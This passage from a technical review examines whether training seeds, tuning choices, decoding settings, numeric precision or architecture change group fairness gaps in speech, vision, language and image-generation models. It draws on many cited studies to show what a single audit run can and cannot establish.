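A wide gap between groups could simply be the result of a bad training run. But a developer who tested the models from all six seeds only on new audiobook recordings would have thought them equally good, because their error rates differed by just 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the error rates differed by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst.

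Because some gaps rise and fall with overall error, Ginjala and colleagues also removed the part of each gap that overall error could predict. This left 81% of the variance between seeds for the ethnicity gap, but only 4% for the worst-to-best ratio between accents. The accent ratio had the largest seed effect in the study, 7.26 times the effect of compression, but nearly all of it came from differences in overall accuracy.

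A small test set does not explain the variation between seeds either. When the accent test set grew from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed.

Because every run began from the same weights, the seed could affect the results only through the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout turned off, the standard deviation across seeds was still 78% as large for the ethnicity gap and more than 90% as large for three other measures. Data order is therefore probably the main cause of the variation, as Ganesh and colleagues also found. The rounding differences that Qian and colleagues studied may also contribute, since the researchers did not control for them.

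The seed mattered much less after training on more varied data. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effects of seed and compression on 30 combinations of group and measure. With 460 hours of training data, varying the seed produced the larger standard deviation on 23 of them. With 960 hours, it did so on only 6, and the two were almost equal for the ethnicity gap. The extra recordings were also harder to transcribe, and quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the change, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the spread between seeds by 37%. Making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one also increased it, by 20% for the ethnicity gap.

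The study covers one architecture, in English, and repeats only the last stage of training. Compression is part of the network's design rather than its training, so the study compares runs with one design setting, not recipes with families. It gives good evidence that a single run can be misleading, but the seed's share could be quite different in another system.

### When is a difference larger than seed noise?

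Ginjala and colleagues turn their result into a rule for comparing two systems when each has been through only one training run. Across the six seeds, the standard deviation of the normalised ethnicity gap was 0.108. The difference between two independent runs varies more than a single run does, by a factor of √2. About 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so the threshold is

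*1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 2.77 × 0.108 = 0.30*

For two systems that both have an overall error rate of 10%, this means the gaps between their best- and worst-served groups have to differ by more than 3 percentage points. A smaller difference could easily be due to the random seeds.

The threshold of 0.30 is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from six runs. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.07 to 0.26, which gives thresholds from about 0.19 to 0.73. The threshold also depends on the recipe. To detect a difference of 0.5 in the worst-to-best ratio for ethnicity, an auditor would need five seeds per system with 460 hours of training data but only one with 960 hours. An auditor therefore can't apply this study's threshold to another product.

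### Choosing the optimiser, batch size and depth

Developers also change training deliberately when they tune a model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested which tuning choices affect fairness. They call their benchmark NH-Fair, for "no harm", because they use it to look for ways to narrow gaps without making any group worse off. Six of its seven image datasets have labels for groups of people, and the seventh is about birds and their backgrounds.

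The study started with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and varied one setting at a time. It tried four optimisers (rules for turning errors into weight changes), six batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 images per update, and four depths from 18 to 101 layers. For each setting, it calculated the standard deviation of the results across the options.

The optimiser had the largest standard deviation in 23 of 35 comparisons, which cover seven datasets and five measures, one of them overall performance rather than fairness. For the gap in performance between groups, the optimiser mattered most on six of the seven datasets, and depth mattered least on five. Since depth is an architectural choice, this fits the argument that recipes matter more. But all the networks were ResNets, so the result does not show what would happen if a developer switched to a vision transformer.

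Tan and colleagues average five runs for each option and publish the standard deviation between runs, so we can compare the effect of changing the optimiser with the effect of repeating the same training. We do this by subtracting variances, as in the worked example with twelve models. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy, or of AUC for the two skin datasets.

| Dataset and groups | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad | Typical standard deviation between runs | Optimiser's share of variance |
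|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, women and men | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 76% |
| Facet, women and men | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 63% |
| FairFace, women and men | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 59% |
| UTKFace, white and other | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, light and dark skin | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 10% |
| HAM10000, younger and older | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0% |

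Changing the optimiser has a real effect on group gaps in the four datasets of ordinary photographs, but there is little or no sign of an effect in the two skin datasets, where the task is to recognise malignant conditions. The gaps in the skin datasets vary a lot between runs, probably because only about 14% of the images show a malignant condition and each group's score depends on few cases. An unfair result would also matter most in these two datasets.

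The optimiser accounts for about three quarters of the variance on CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair, but the best and worst optimisers differ by only 1.1 points. No optimiser was fairest on every dataset. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had the smallest gap on CelebA but the largest on FairFace, so an auditor could not use the optimiser to tell which of two models was fairer.

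Starting from weights pretrained on a large image collection instead of random weights usually raised accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gaps. The worst-served group's accuracy tended to rise along with everyone else's. Tan and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness under their "no harm" standard, but an auditor who looks only at the gap might see no change.

The same applies to their favourite method, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images. They conclude that it consistently makes groups more equal. However, on the six datasets with groups of people, the gap between groups narrowed on only two and widened by less than a point on each of the other four. The worst-served group's score rose on five datasets and stayed the same on one, so the method does help that group, but its main benefit is not a reduction in inequality.

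### Stopping earlier

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by stopping its training sooner. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model sentences that mentioned two people with different occupations and used a pronoun that clearly referred to one of them. The model had to choose whether the person in a given occupation was male, female or of unspecified gender.

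One study of Pythia measured how far the model was from being certain of the correct answer for each sentence, then compared sentences where the answer was "male" with sentences where it was "female". Stopping training after about 80,000 of the full 143,000 steps would have reduced the gap between the two groups from 0.73 to 0.05, but it would also have lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a general language test, by 1.7%.

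This is a large change for such a small trade-off, but stopping early did not make the model better at recognising women. The gap opened after step 80,000 because the model improved on "male" answers without a matching improvement on "female" ones, and stopping early mainly gives up the improvement on "male" answers. Patel and colleagues say that this works around the bias instead of truly mitigating it. The result also depends on their new measure. An older measure, which counts only how often the model picks the stereotyped answer, shows no detectable change around that step.

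Patel and colleagues also studied only one training run. They repeated their tests with five seeds, but these changed the order of the answer options in the prompt, not the training. The gap was statistically significant after step 80,000 and persisted, so it was not limited to one checkpoint. In another run, though, the gap might open earlier, later or not at all. A developer who adopted "stop at step 80,000" as part of a recipe would have to check this.

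van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide repeated runs for smaller versions of Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. General accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, although the models agreed only moderately on individual answers. Gender-bias scores varied a lot. The researchers attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or poor-quality questions, and not to real differences in bias.

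That explanation is plausible for paired-sentence tests, which have many near-ties. It does not fit the speech results, where using nearly four times as many test recordings barely changed the spread between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that two of their ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in error during training. Yahia and colleagues estimated seed noise from ten Pythia runs of this size. If they included the two outliers, their estimate may be too high for normal training, and the corpus may matter more than it appeared to.

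### Can one run represent its recipe?

A difference between seeds is part of the run effect, not the recipe effect. Seed studies show that a result for one model may not apply to the rest of its family, but they don't support auditing recipes instead, because the result may also not apply to another run of the same recipe.

Suppose an auditor allows a normalised gap of up to 0.6, and a recipe produces an average gap of 0.5. If gaps are normally distributed with the standard deviation that Ginjala and colleagues found, about 18% of runs would fail. Each run of a recipe with an average gap of 0.7 would have about an 18% chance of passing, so a developer who trained it five times and submitted the best run would pass 62% of the time. The submitted model might be within the limit, but its result would not reliably predict the next run's gap.

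Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that created it. If the hospital buys a fixed set of weights, it needs an audit of that artifact, and it doesn't matter what other seeds would have produced. If the vendor retrains the product every few months, the hospital needs to know about the procedure. Keeping the same seed would not make the old audit apply, since even exact repeats of the training can differ.

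Auditing the procedure requires several runs, and repeating all of pretraining is often too expensive. Repeating only the final stage costs much less, and it revealed a large spread in the speech system. But it leaves out any variation that pretraining would add, so the spread for the full recipe may well be larger.

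## Can group gaps change when the trained model stays the same?

A buyer who receives a fixed set of weights does not have to worry about training seeds, but running the model still involves choices that training does not settle, such as the method for selecting a language model's words and how precisely a processor rounds numbers. Rounding rarely changes an audit's conclusion, but the way a model generates text can change which of two models looks more biased.

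### How a masked diffusion model writes

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A user can adjust how randomly each token is chosen, mainly through a setting called temperature, but cannot change the order.

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, called masks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank at once, and a rule determines which predictions to keep. The software fixes those tokens in place, and the model uses them as context when it predicts the remaining blanks again. It can therefore write the end of a sentence before the beginning.

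Three decoding settings control this process. The first is the order in which the software fixes tokens, which may be random or may start with the positions where the model is most confident. The second is the number of tokens it fixes per step. Fixing more is faster, but the model predicts them separately, so they may not fit together. It might produce "She took his coat" when "She took her coat" and "He took his coat" were both more likely. The third is the block length. The software can divide the answer into blocks and finish one before starting the next. With single-token blocks, the model writes from left to right.

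### Three models at 24 settings

Saito and colleagues tested how much these settings affect social bias. They gave 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of BBQ to LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They tried all 24 combinations of three block lengths, two orders and four speeds. When a question contained enough information to answer it, the bias scores stayed close to zero. The table shows the scores for the other half of the questions, which lacked that information. A score of 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotyped. The percentages in brackets show how often the model failed to answer in the required format. All results in the table use blocks of 128 tokens.

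| Order | Tokens per step | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 1 | 0.121 (0.1%) | 0.130 (0.1%) | 0.089 (1.4%) |
| Random | 1 | 0.122 (2.1%) | 0.138 (2.5%) | 0.187 (7.5%) |
| Most confident first | 8 | 0.110 (11.2%) | 0.111 (9.0%) | 0.320 (95.0%) |
| Random | 8 | 0.116 (24.1%) | 0.157 (19.2%) | 0.196 (18.8%) |

Every model's bias score changed by more than 40% across all 24 settings. But at some of these settings the models often failed to give usable answers, and the score excludes those failures. At its worst setting, Dream failed on 99.6% of the questions, leaving about 40 usable answers out of 10,000.

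The two LLaDA models' scores varied much less when the models wrote one token at a time. LLaDA's score stayed between 0.121 and 0.126 at all six one-token settings, and the model failed on at most 3.4% of the questions. Most of the variation in its score appeared at faster settings, where failures were also more common, so some of that variation may come from differences in which questions the model answered.

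Dream provides better evidence that the settings matter. At one token per step, switching from confident to random order roughly doubled its score, from 0.089 to 0.187. Assuming failures were equally common on both kinds of question, they could explain this difference only if nearly all the missing answers would have gone against the stereotype. Dream was the least biased of the three models in confident order but the most biased in random order, so a buyer who compared them at only one setting could have picked the wrong one.

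Saito and colleagues then trained the models to reduce the bias. Fine-tuning LLaDA on correct final answers lowered its bias score at the default settings from 0.123 to 0.015. At settings where fewer than 5% of answers failed, the original model's scores ranged from 0.111 to 0.150 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.006 to 0.035. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the bias but only slightly narrowed the range. An auditor with a limit of 0.02 would pass the fine-tuned model at some of these settings and fail it at others.

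A second method, in which the model learns from later stages of its own answers, lowered the default score only to 0.064. But it kept LLaDA's rank among the three models largely stable, whereas with fine-tuning the rank varied from first to third. A penalty for giving unequal probabilities to words for different groups generally reduced the variation for LLaDA, but adding it to fine-tuning increased the variation for LLaDA-1.5. The researchers trained each version once, so some of these differences could be due to the random seed.

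### Why LLaDA wrote so few female managers

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, traced a similar effect to its causes. They asked LLaDA for short stories about people in 60 occupations. Before the model wrote anything, they recorded how it split probability between female and male pronouns at the position early in the story where a gendered pronoun was most likely to appear. They call this split the model's belief. To check the method, they generated 120 stories per prompt with slower settings that should reproduce the model's probabilities. The pronouns in these stories followed the beliefs closely, with a correlation of 0.97.

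LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a manager being a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote with its default rule had a female manager.

The default rule draws a token for every blank and keeps the draws to which the model gave the highest probability. Suppose the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%. The software is less likely to keep a drawn "she" than a drawn "he". When it discards "she", it draws again at the next step and may get "he". Che and colleagues call this "peeking", because the rule uses the drawn token to decide which positions to fix. In one real step, a position that had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28. It ranked 3rd under a rule that considers only how certain the model is about each position, and not which token was drawn.

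For LLaDA, the researchers estimate that peeking multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3. In the example, the odds of "she" are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by 2.3 gives 0.29, so peeking lowers the probability of "she" from 40% to about 22% (0.29/1.29) without changing the model's weights.

Peeking alone cannot explain the result for managers, because it favours the majority option. With a 66% probability of a female manager, the same factor would raise the share of women to about 82%. The reversal also depends on the order in which the model writes. When LLaDA first fixes the positions where its predictions have the highest probability, it tends to write context that makes a male character more likely. By the time it reaches the first pronoun, "he" may have become the majority option, which peeking then favours.

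To test this explanation, Che and colleagues paused LLaDA's stories just before the first gendered word and finished them all in random order. For occupations where the model had initially given men and women roughly equal probability, 69% of the main characters were men if LLaDA had written the beginning in confident order, compared with 49% if it had written the beginning in random order. With the default rule, the share of men for these occupations also rose with speed, from 55% at one token per step to 80% at four.

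Replacing the peeking rule takes one line of code, but it removes only part of the problem. Across the 60 occupations, the researchers measured how strongly the log-odds of a female character depended on the log-odds of the belief. A slope of 1 would mean that the stories matched the belief, and a slope above 1 would mean that they exaggerated it. The slope was 1.80 with peeking and 1.53 without. Much of the remaining exaggeration probably comes from the low temperature, since the slope without peeking was close to 1 with a higher temperature and one token per step. But the text was much less fluent at that temperature.

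The proposed solution is to choose the main character's gender first, write the pronoun into the blank text, and have the model fill in the rest using its usual rule. When the target was equal numbers of women and men, LLaDA and Dream both came within 1.4 points of it. A developer could therefore pass an audit of gender balance in stories without changing the weights, or fail one by choosing a faster setting.

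Other problems remained under every decoding rule. When a text introduced someone with the pronoun "xe", LLaDA used the wrong pronoun about 95% of the time, and the probabilities it assigned before writing predicted almost exactly that rate. The cause is what the model learned, so changing the decoding rule would not be enough to fix this problem.

### Are left-to-right models steadier?

Left-to-right models have fewer settings that could change a group gap. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, the software draws directly from the model's probabilities. Qwen2.5 7B, which Che and colleagues used for comparison, wrote female main characters in 78.6% of stories at these settings and in 81.7% when it always chose the most likely token, a difference of only 3.1 points.

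This small difference is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages over all the occupations. Always choosing the most likely token could produce more female nurses and fewer female mechanics, which would partly cancel in the average. Saito and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which temperature and similar settings changed the bias scores of left-to-right models. Such models are probably steadier because they generate tokens in a fixed order, but an auditor should still record the temperature.

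### Guidance strength in image generators

Many image generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. The model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. As Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain, it makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

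*guided prediction = prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)*

At a scale of 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A higher scale exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. If the model associates "lawyer" with men, a higher scale may therefore increase the share of men in its output.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect for 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, a recent image generator, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points across five guidance scales from 1 to 5. Some of this variation is chance, but not all of it, because changing only the guidance step reduced it to 8.4 points. Most of the effect occurs at low scales, and the recommended scales are 3 to 5, so many users would see a smaller change.

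Group gaps can also change in debiased models. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, that researchers had adjusted for fairness at a scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women varied by 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other. As with LLaDA, a repair tested at one setting did not make the model equally fair at others.

Rahman and colleagues therefore judge a model by its worst gap over a chosen set of scales. They measured how masculine a classifier rated the people in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and allowed the average rating to differ from an even 0.5 by at most 0.10. To save computation, they trained a small model to predict these ratings without generating the images. The worst gap was between 0.37 and 0.47 for lawyers and between 0.41 and 0.51 for librarians, so Stable Diffusion failed on both. For scientists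 it was between 0.07 and 0.17, which was inconclusive. These intervals don't include the small model's errors, but in tests on lawyers and librarians its ratings were off by no more than about 0.07 on average, too little to change either result. The lawyer images were strongly masculine at every scale, so an auditor who tested only one scale would have reached the same verdict for lawyers.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that image-generation settings other than guidance could also increase or reduce bias in the same trained model. Developers usually tune these settings for quality and speed.

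### Does rounding change the verdict?

A model that approves or rejects people can do so by comparing each person's score with a threshold. Processors can save time by rounding numbers more coarsely, which slightly changes the scores and can move someone across the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* tested this with decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. A language model with 4 billion parameters made 204,204 decisions. TF32, a common form of this faster arithmetic, changed 41 of them on one graphics processor and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000 on each. It changed none of the audit verdicts that the researchers had planned to test.

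The two processors changed decisions about partly different sets of people. So the outcome for anyone near the threshold could depend on which processor the company used, even though the group gaps hardly changed.

Coarser formats had larger effects. The researchers also ran a 24-billion-parameter model in software that stores numbers in 8 bits. This also rounds the weights, so strictly speaking the model is no longer the same. When predicting who was employed, the 8-bit version selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, and the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) fell from 5.2 to 3.9. With a limit of 5 points for each gap, the model went from failing both fairness tests to passing both.

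The gap in selection rates had narrowed mostly because the 8-bit version chose more people at an unchanged threshold, so that version wasn't necessarily fairer. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed that test again. The equalized-odds gap stayed just within the limit, but chance could explain its fall.

The study does not show that ordinary changes in precision routinely reverse audit conclusions. At the planned thresholds, pass-or-fail verdicts changed only when the 95% interval for the gap included the limit, which meant the sample had already left them uncertain. An auditor who reported that interval would have warned the buyer that the verdict was close.

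### What a recipe result covers

An audit of a recipe holds only for the decoding settings that the auditor used, so its record has to state them. The settings also affect comparisons between recipes. LLaDA's default rule peeks, while the one in Dream's example code does not. An auditor who ran each model at its defaults could attribute a difference to training when the rule for fixing tokens had caused part of it. To isolate the recipe's effect, the auditor should run both models at the same settings, and ideally repeat the comparison at others, because Saito and colleagues found that the ranking can change. A buyer who only wants to know which product will treat people more equally in use should test each at the settings it will run with.

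Testing the vendor's settings may be enough if users can't change them. When users can change a setting, as they often can with guidance strength, the auditor has to test the range they are likely to choose.

The amount of extra testing depends on the type of model. For a classifier, it may be enough to repeat the audit on the hardware and number format that the buyer will use. An audit of a left-to-right language model also needs to report the temperature, and an audit of a masked diffusion model needs to report the unmasking order, unmasking speed and block length. Because the pretraining objective largely determines a model's type, knowing the recipe helps an auditor decide which settings to vary, even when the auditor cannot use it to predict the size of the gap.

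## When does architecture or family matter more than the recipe?

Most of the experiments so far used the same or nearly the same architecture throughout, so they were unlikely to find a large effect of architecture. Researchers who compared different architectures have sometimes concluded that architecture is a major source of bias. They reason that it restricts what a network can learn from any data. For example, a convolutional network builds up its picture of a face from small neighbouring areas, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the image from the first layer. If one architecture relied heavily on fine skin texture, which cameras record less clearly on dark skin, more balanced data or a different optimiser might do little to close the gap. An auditor would then learn more from knowing the architecture than from knowing the recipe.

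To test this, a study has to change the architecture and hold the recipe fixed. Few studies manage it.

### A search for fairer face recognition

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) made the boldest version of the claim, that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Until then, most attempts to make face recognition fairer had changed the data or the training, with limited success. The paper also cited earlier work in which untrained networks with random weights were biased in much the same way as trained ones. That suggests training is not the only source of the bias, but the photographs could be responsible rather than the network. Similarly, the patients or labels may explain the race gap in the untrained X-ray encoder that Lotfinia and colleagues tested.

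Dooley and colleagues trained 29 architectures on CelebA and VGGFace2, two large collections of face photographs, using equal numbers of men and women. In a face-recognition network, photographs of the same person should have representations close together. For each photograph, the researchers counted how many pictures of other people were closer than a picture of the same person. Their fairness measure, rank disparity, is the difference between the average counts for men and women. A disparity of 2 means that, on average, two more pictures of other people rank ahead of the correct match for one gender than for the other.

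Each architecture was trained 9 to 13 times with different loss functions, optimisers and learning rates, for a total of 355 runs. Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so picking the most accurate model is a poor way to find a fair one. The best settings also depended on the architecture. On CelebA, an Xception network had its best trade-offs between error and disparity with one loss function, and an Inception-ResNet had its best with two others.

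The researchers then used an automated search to look for a better design. They started from the dual path network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both collections, and allowed nine options for each of the three operations in its repeating block. That gives 9³ = 729 possible designs. The search program trained candidates briefly, gave the promising ones more training, and used the results to choose what to try next. It varied the loss function, optimiser and learning rate along with the design.

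On VGGFace2, the search found a network with a rank disparity of 0.23 and an error of 3.66%, compared with 0.27 and 3.56% for DPN. The networks it found were also fairer than existing ones on datasets labelled by race and age, although the search had used only gender. They seemed to encode less about gender, too. A simple classifier could identify gender from the last layer of the VGGFace2 network 70% of the time, compared with 86–91% for three versions of DPN.

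A joint search makes sense for an engineer who wants a fair model, but it can't show that the design made the model fair. The winning network may differ from DPN in its loss function, optimiser and learning rate as well as its block. Those settings matter. On one outside collection of faces, a DPN was 93.0% accurate when trained with SGD and 78.7% when trained with AdamW. To isolate the effect of the design, the researchers would have to train the new network and DPN with identical settings.

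The paper does include a small crossed comparison, which the researchers ran for another purpose. They applied three existing fairness methods to four networks trained on VGGFace2. The first method flips some training labels for the better-served group, the second gives the groups different margins in the loss function, and the third adds a small network that removes information about gender. The table shows the rank disparities.

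| Network | No added method | Flipped labels | Different margins | Gender removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DPN | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ReXNet | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Swin | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The network and the fairness method each account for about 13% of the variation in these figures. The other 74% comes from particular combinations of the two, or from chance. Flipping labels narrowed the gap in the network found by the search and widened it in the other three. On CelebA, flipping labels cut one searched network's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 and raised another's from 1.96 to 4.50.

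These shares are rough. The four networks were already among the best performers, and each kept its own loss function and optimiser. With one figure per combination, we also can't separate a real interaction from seed noise, and some architectures in the study varied a lot between seeds. But if much of the 74% reflects a real interaction, an auditor couldn't learn much about the gap from the architecture or the fairness method alone. The full set of 355 runs would allow a better estimate, since every architecture went through at least nine settings and the researchers released the raw results.

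### Transformers and convolutional networks

*Biased Attention* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) compared two architecture families in vision and concluded that transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks. The researchers further trained four networks of each type to recognise CEOs, engineers, nurses and school teachers in photographs. In one training set, every occupation was half men and half women. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They then measured how much less accurate each network was on a balanced test when trained on the skewed set instead of the balanced one. The transformers lost 17 percentage points on average and the convolutional networks 11, though one convolutional network, ResNet152, lost 18.

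The recipe differed between the two types. Mandal and colleagues eventually retrained every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks. Freezing most of a network's layers limits how much a skewed gender ratio can affect it, which could explain the whole difference. The transformers also seem to have learned the task badly. The published figures imply that they were right only about 45% of the time after training on the balanced set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The convolutional networks were right roughly 55–75% of the time.

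The second experiment used CLIP, which comes with image encoders of both types. OpenAI trained both on the same captioned images with the same objective, so this comparison holds much more of the recipe fixed. Mandal and colleagues had CLIP choose the best match from 100 occupations for photographs of men and women. They then calculated what share of the answers went to the three most common occupations for each gender.

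| Image encoder | Type | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | Convolutional | 47% | 49% |
| ResNet 50x4 | Convolutional | 46% | 56% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 50% | 54% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 45% | 63% |

The answers for women were about 6 points more concentrated with transformers than with convolutional networks. However, the two transformers, which differ mainly in patch size, are 9 points apart. Concentration also measures stereotyping only indirectly, since the most common answers for men with ViT-B/32 included "hairdresser". With only two encoders of each type, the 6-point gap is weak evidence for a general difference. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture family across 131 CLIP models, though few of those were convolutional.

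Brinkmann and colleagues found that transformers can have opposite associations depending on how developers train them, so "transformer" is probably too broad a label to predict bias.

### Detecting fake faces

A phone that unlocks by face has to reject printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) asked whether transformers do this more equally across ethnic groups. They trained three networks on images of African and East Asian people and also tested them on Central Asian people, who were not in the training data. The error rate in the table is the average of the share of attacks that the system accepts and the share of genuine faces that it rejects.

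| Network | Starting weights | Error, African | Error, East Asian | Ratio | Genuine Central Asian faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | Random | 1.35% | 0.41% | 3.3 | 2.04% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | Pretrained | 0.66% | 0.53% | 1.2 | 2.89% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | Pretrained | 0.34% | 0.24% | 1.4 | 10.44% |

Ntung and colleagues report that DeiT-S, a transformer, reduced the gap between African and East Asian people by 83%, from 0.75 points to 0.13. But that percentage compares two different measures. The 0.75 is the accuracy gap of an older system that uses hand-designed texture features instead of a neural network, while the 0.13 is DeiT-S's gap in averaged error rate. ResNet18 is a better comparison. It made fewer errors than DeiT-S in both groups and had a gap of 0.10 points, so there is no sign that the transformer was fairer for the groups in the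 training data.

The two transformers differ more from each other than DeiT-S differs from ResNet18. ViT-Tiny made 3.3 times as many errors on African people as on East Asian people, compared with 1.2 times for DeiT-S. Pretraining is a plausible reason, because a network that starts from random weights has to learn what faces look like from a fairly small dataset. But DeiT-S is also much larger, and ViT-Tiny's training was unstable. Restarting it was enough to lower overall accuracy from 96.5% to as low as 92%, so another run might have had a quite different ethnic gap. The comparison shows that models in the same architecture family can have different gaps, but it can't separate the effects of pretraining, size and seed. Ntung and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and pretraining probably both contributed to DeiT-S's results, and suggest varying the pretraining data in future work.

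The results for Central Asian people are better evidence for an effect of architecture. ResNet18 rejected more than 10% of their genuine faces, while both transformers, including the one without pretraining, rejected fewer than 3%.

Most of that difference may come from the threshold, though. ResNet18 ranked genuine faces above fakes almost perfectly on the Central Asian test images, with an AUC of 0.9987 compared with 0.9997 for DeiT-S. If each system used the threshold at which its two error rates are equal, ResNet18 would reject about 1.9% of genuine faces and DeiT-S about 0.9%. A developer could therefore remove most of the problem by adjusting the threshold instead of replacing the network, but would need some Central Asian images to discover that the threshold was wrong.

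### One component in a model of pupils

The best-controlled evidence for architecture comes from education software. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* compares four networks that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. All four had the same training pupils and the same test pupils, and the data included 15.9 million answers to maths questions. The study compared pupils eligible for free school meals, a common sign of poverty in the UK, with other pupils.

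Their measure, ABROCA, is the area between two curves, one for each group, that show the model's true positive rate at every false positive rate. It is zero if the model ranks answers equally well in both groups at every threshold.

| Network | How it works | AUC | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | Updates a running summary of the pupil | 0.765 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | Stores progress in a separate memory | 0.757 | 0.018 |
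| SAKT | Uses attention to look back at past answers | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| AKT | Uses attention and the difficulty of each question | 0.807 | 0.023 |
| AKT without question difficulty | Uses attention only | 0.766 | 0.018 |

The most accurate network, AKT, was also the most biased. Chance in training does not explain this, because training with three different seeds changed ABROCA by only 0.0003 for AKT and 0.0006 for DKT. The researchers also tried two changes to the recipe. One gave more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and answer, and the other penalised the network if a second network could predict a pupil's group from the first network's internal representation. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 unless it also ruined the model's accuracy. Switching from DKT to AKT changed ABROCA by 0.005, so here the architecture mattered more than the seed or the tested recipe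 changes.

This result supports the case for architecture, but the bias increased when the design gave the model more information. DKT, DKVMN and SAKT process a pupil's history in very different ways and have the same ABROCA, so the choice between attention and other kinds of network made no visible difference. AKT's extra component identifies the exact question, out of 27,613, while the other networks receive only the skill it tests, out of 296. When the researchers removed that component, both the extra accuracy and the extra bias disappeared. An auditor who had tested SAKT and extended the result to AKT, because both use attention, would have missed the extra bias.

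The added bias is also small and depends on the measure. The gap in AUC between poorer and other pupils grew from 1.8 to 2.3 points, but overall AUC rose by more than 4 points, so predictions for poorer pupils almost certainly improved too. At a threshold of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap was between 0.089 and 0.092 for all four networks and was lowest for AKT.

On a second dataset, from the Open University, the four networks had ABROCA values of 0.015 to 0.019 for gender, with no clear difference between architectures. Changing the seed could move a value by as much as 0.0034. The definition of a correct answer mattered much more. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a correct answer from 70 to 40, the official pass mark, the values rose to between 0.032 and 0.039. The threshold is part of the training data and so of the recipe, but changing it also changed the test.

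### Similar gaps in 34 eye models

*Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) found hardly any difference in fairness between models. The study compared 34 image encoders on 39 tasks, such as detecting glaucoma or grading diabetic eye disease. The encoders had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, chest X-rays, tissue slides or eye images, with many different objectives. The researchers then fine-tuned them all the same way, apart from learning rates chosen for each encoder, and repeated every run with three seeds.

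Zoellin and colleagues plotted each encoder's accuracy for patients under 60 against its accuracy for older patients, and the points lay close together, mostly along a line. The same was true for women and men. They conclude that the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the accuracy gaps, and they suspect the data used for fine-tuning and testing.

This is evidence against a large effect of architecture, but also against a large effect of pretraining, usually the most expensive part of the recipe. It is weak evidence about convolutional networks in particular, since only two of the 34 encoders were convolutional and one of those started from random weights. The researchers didn't vary the mix of patients used for fine-tuning, so they couldn't confirm their explanation.

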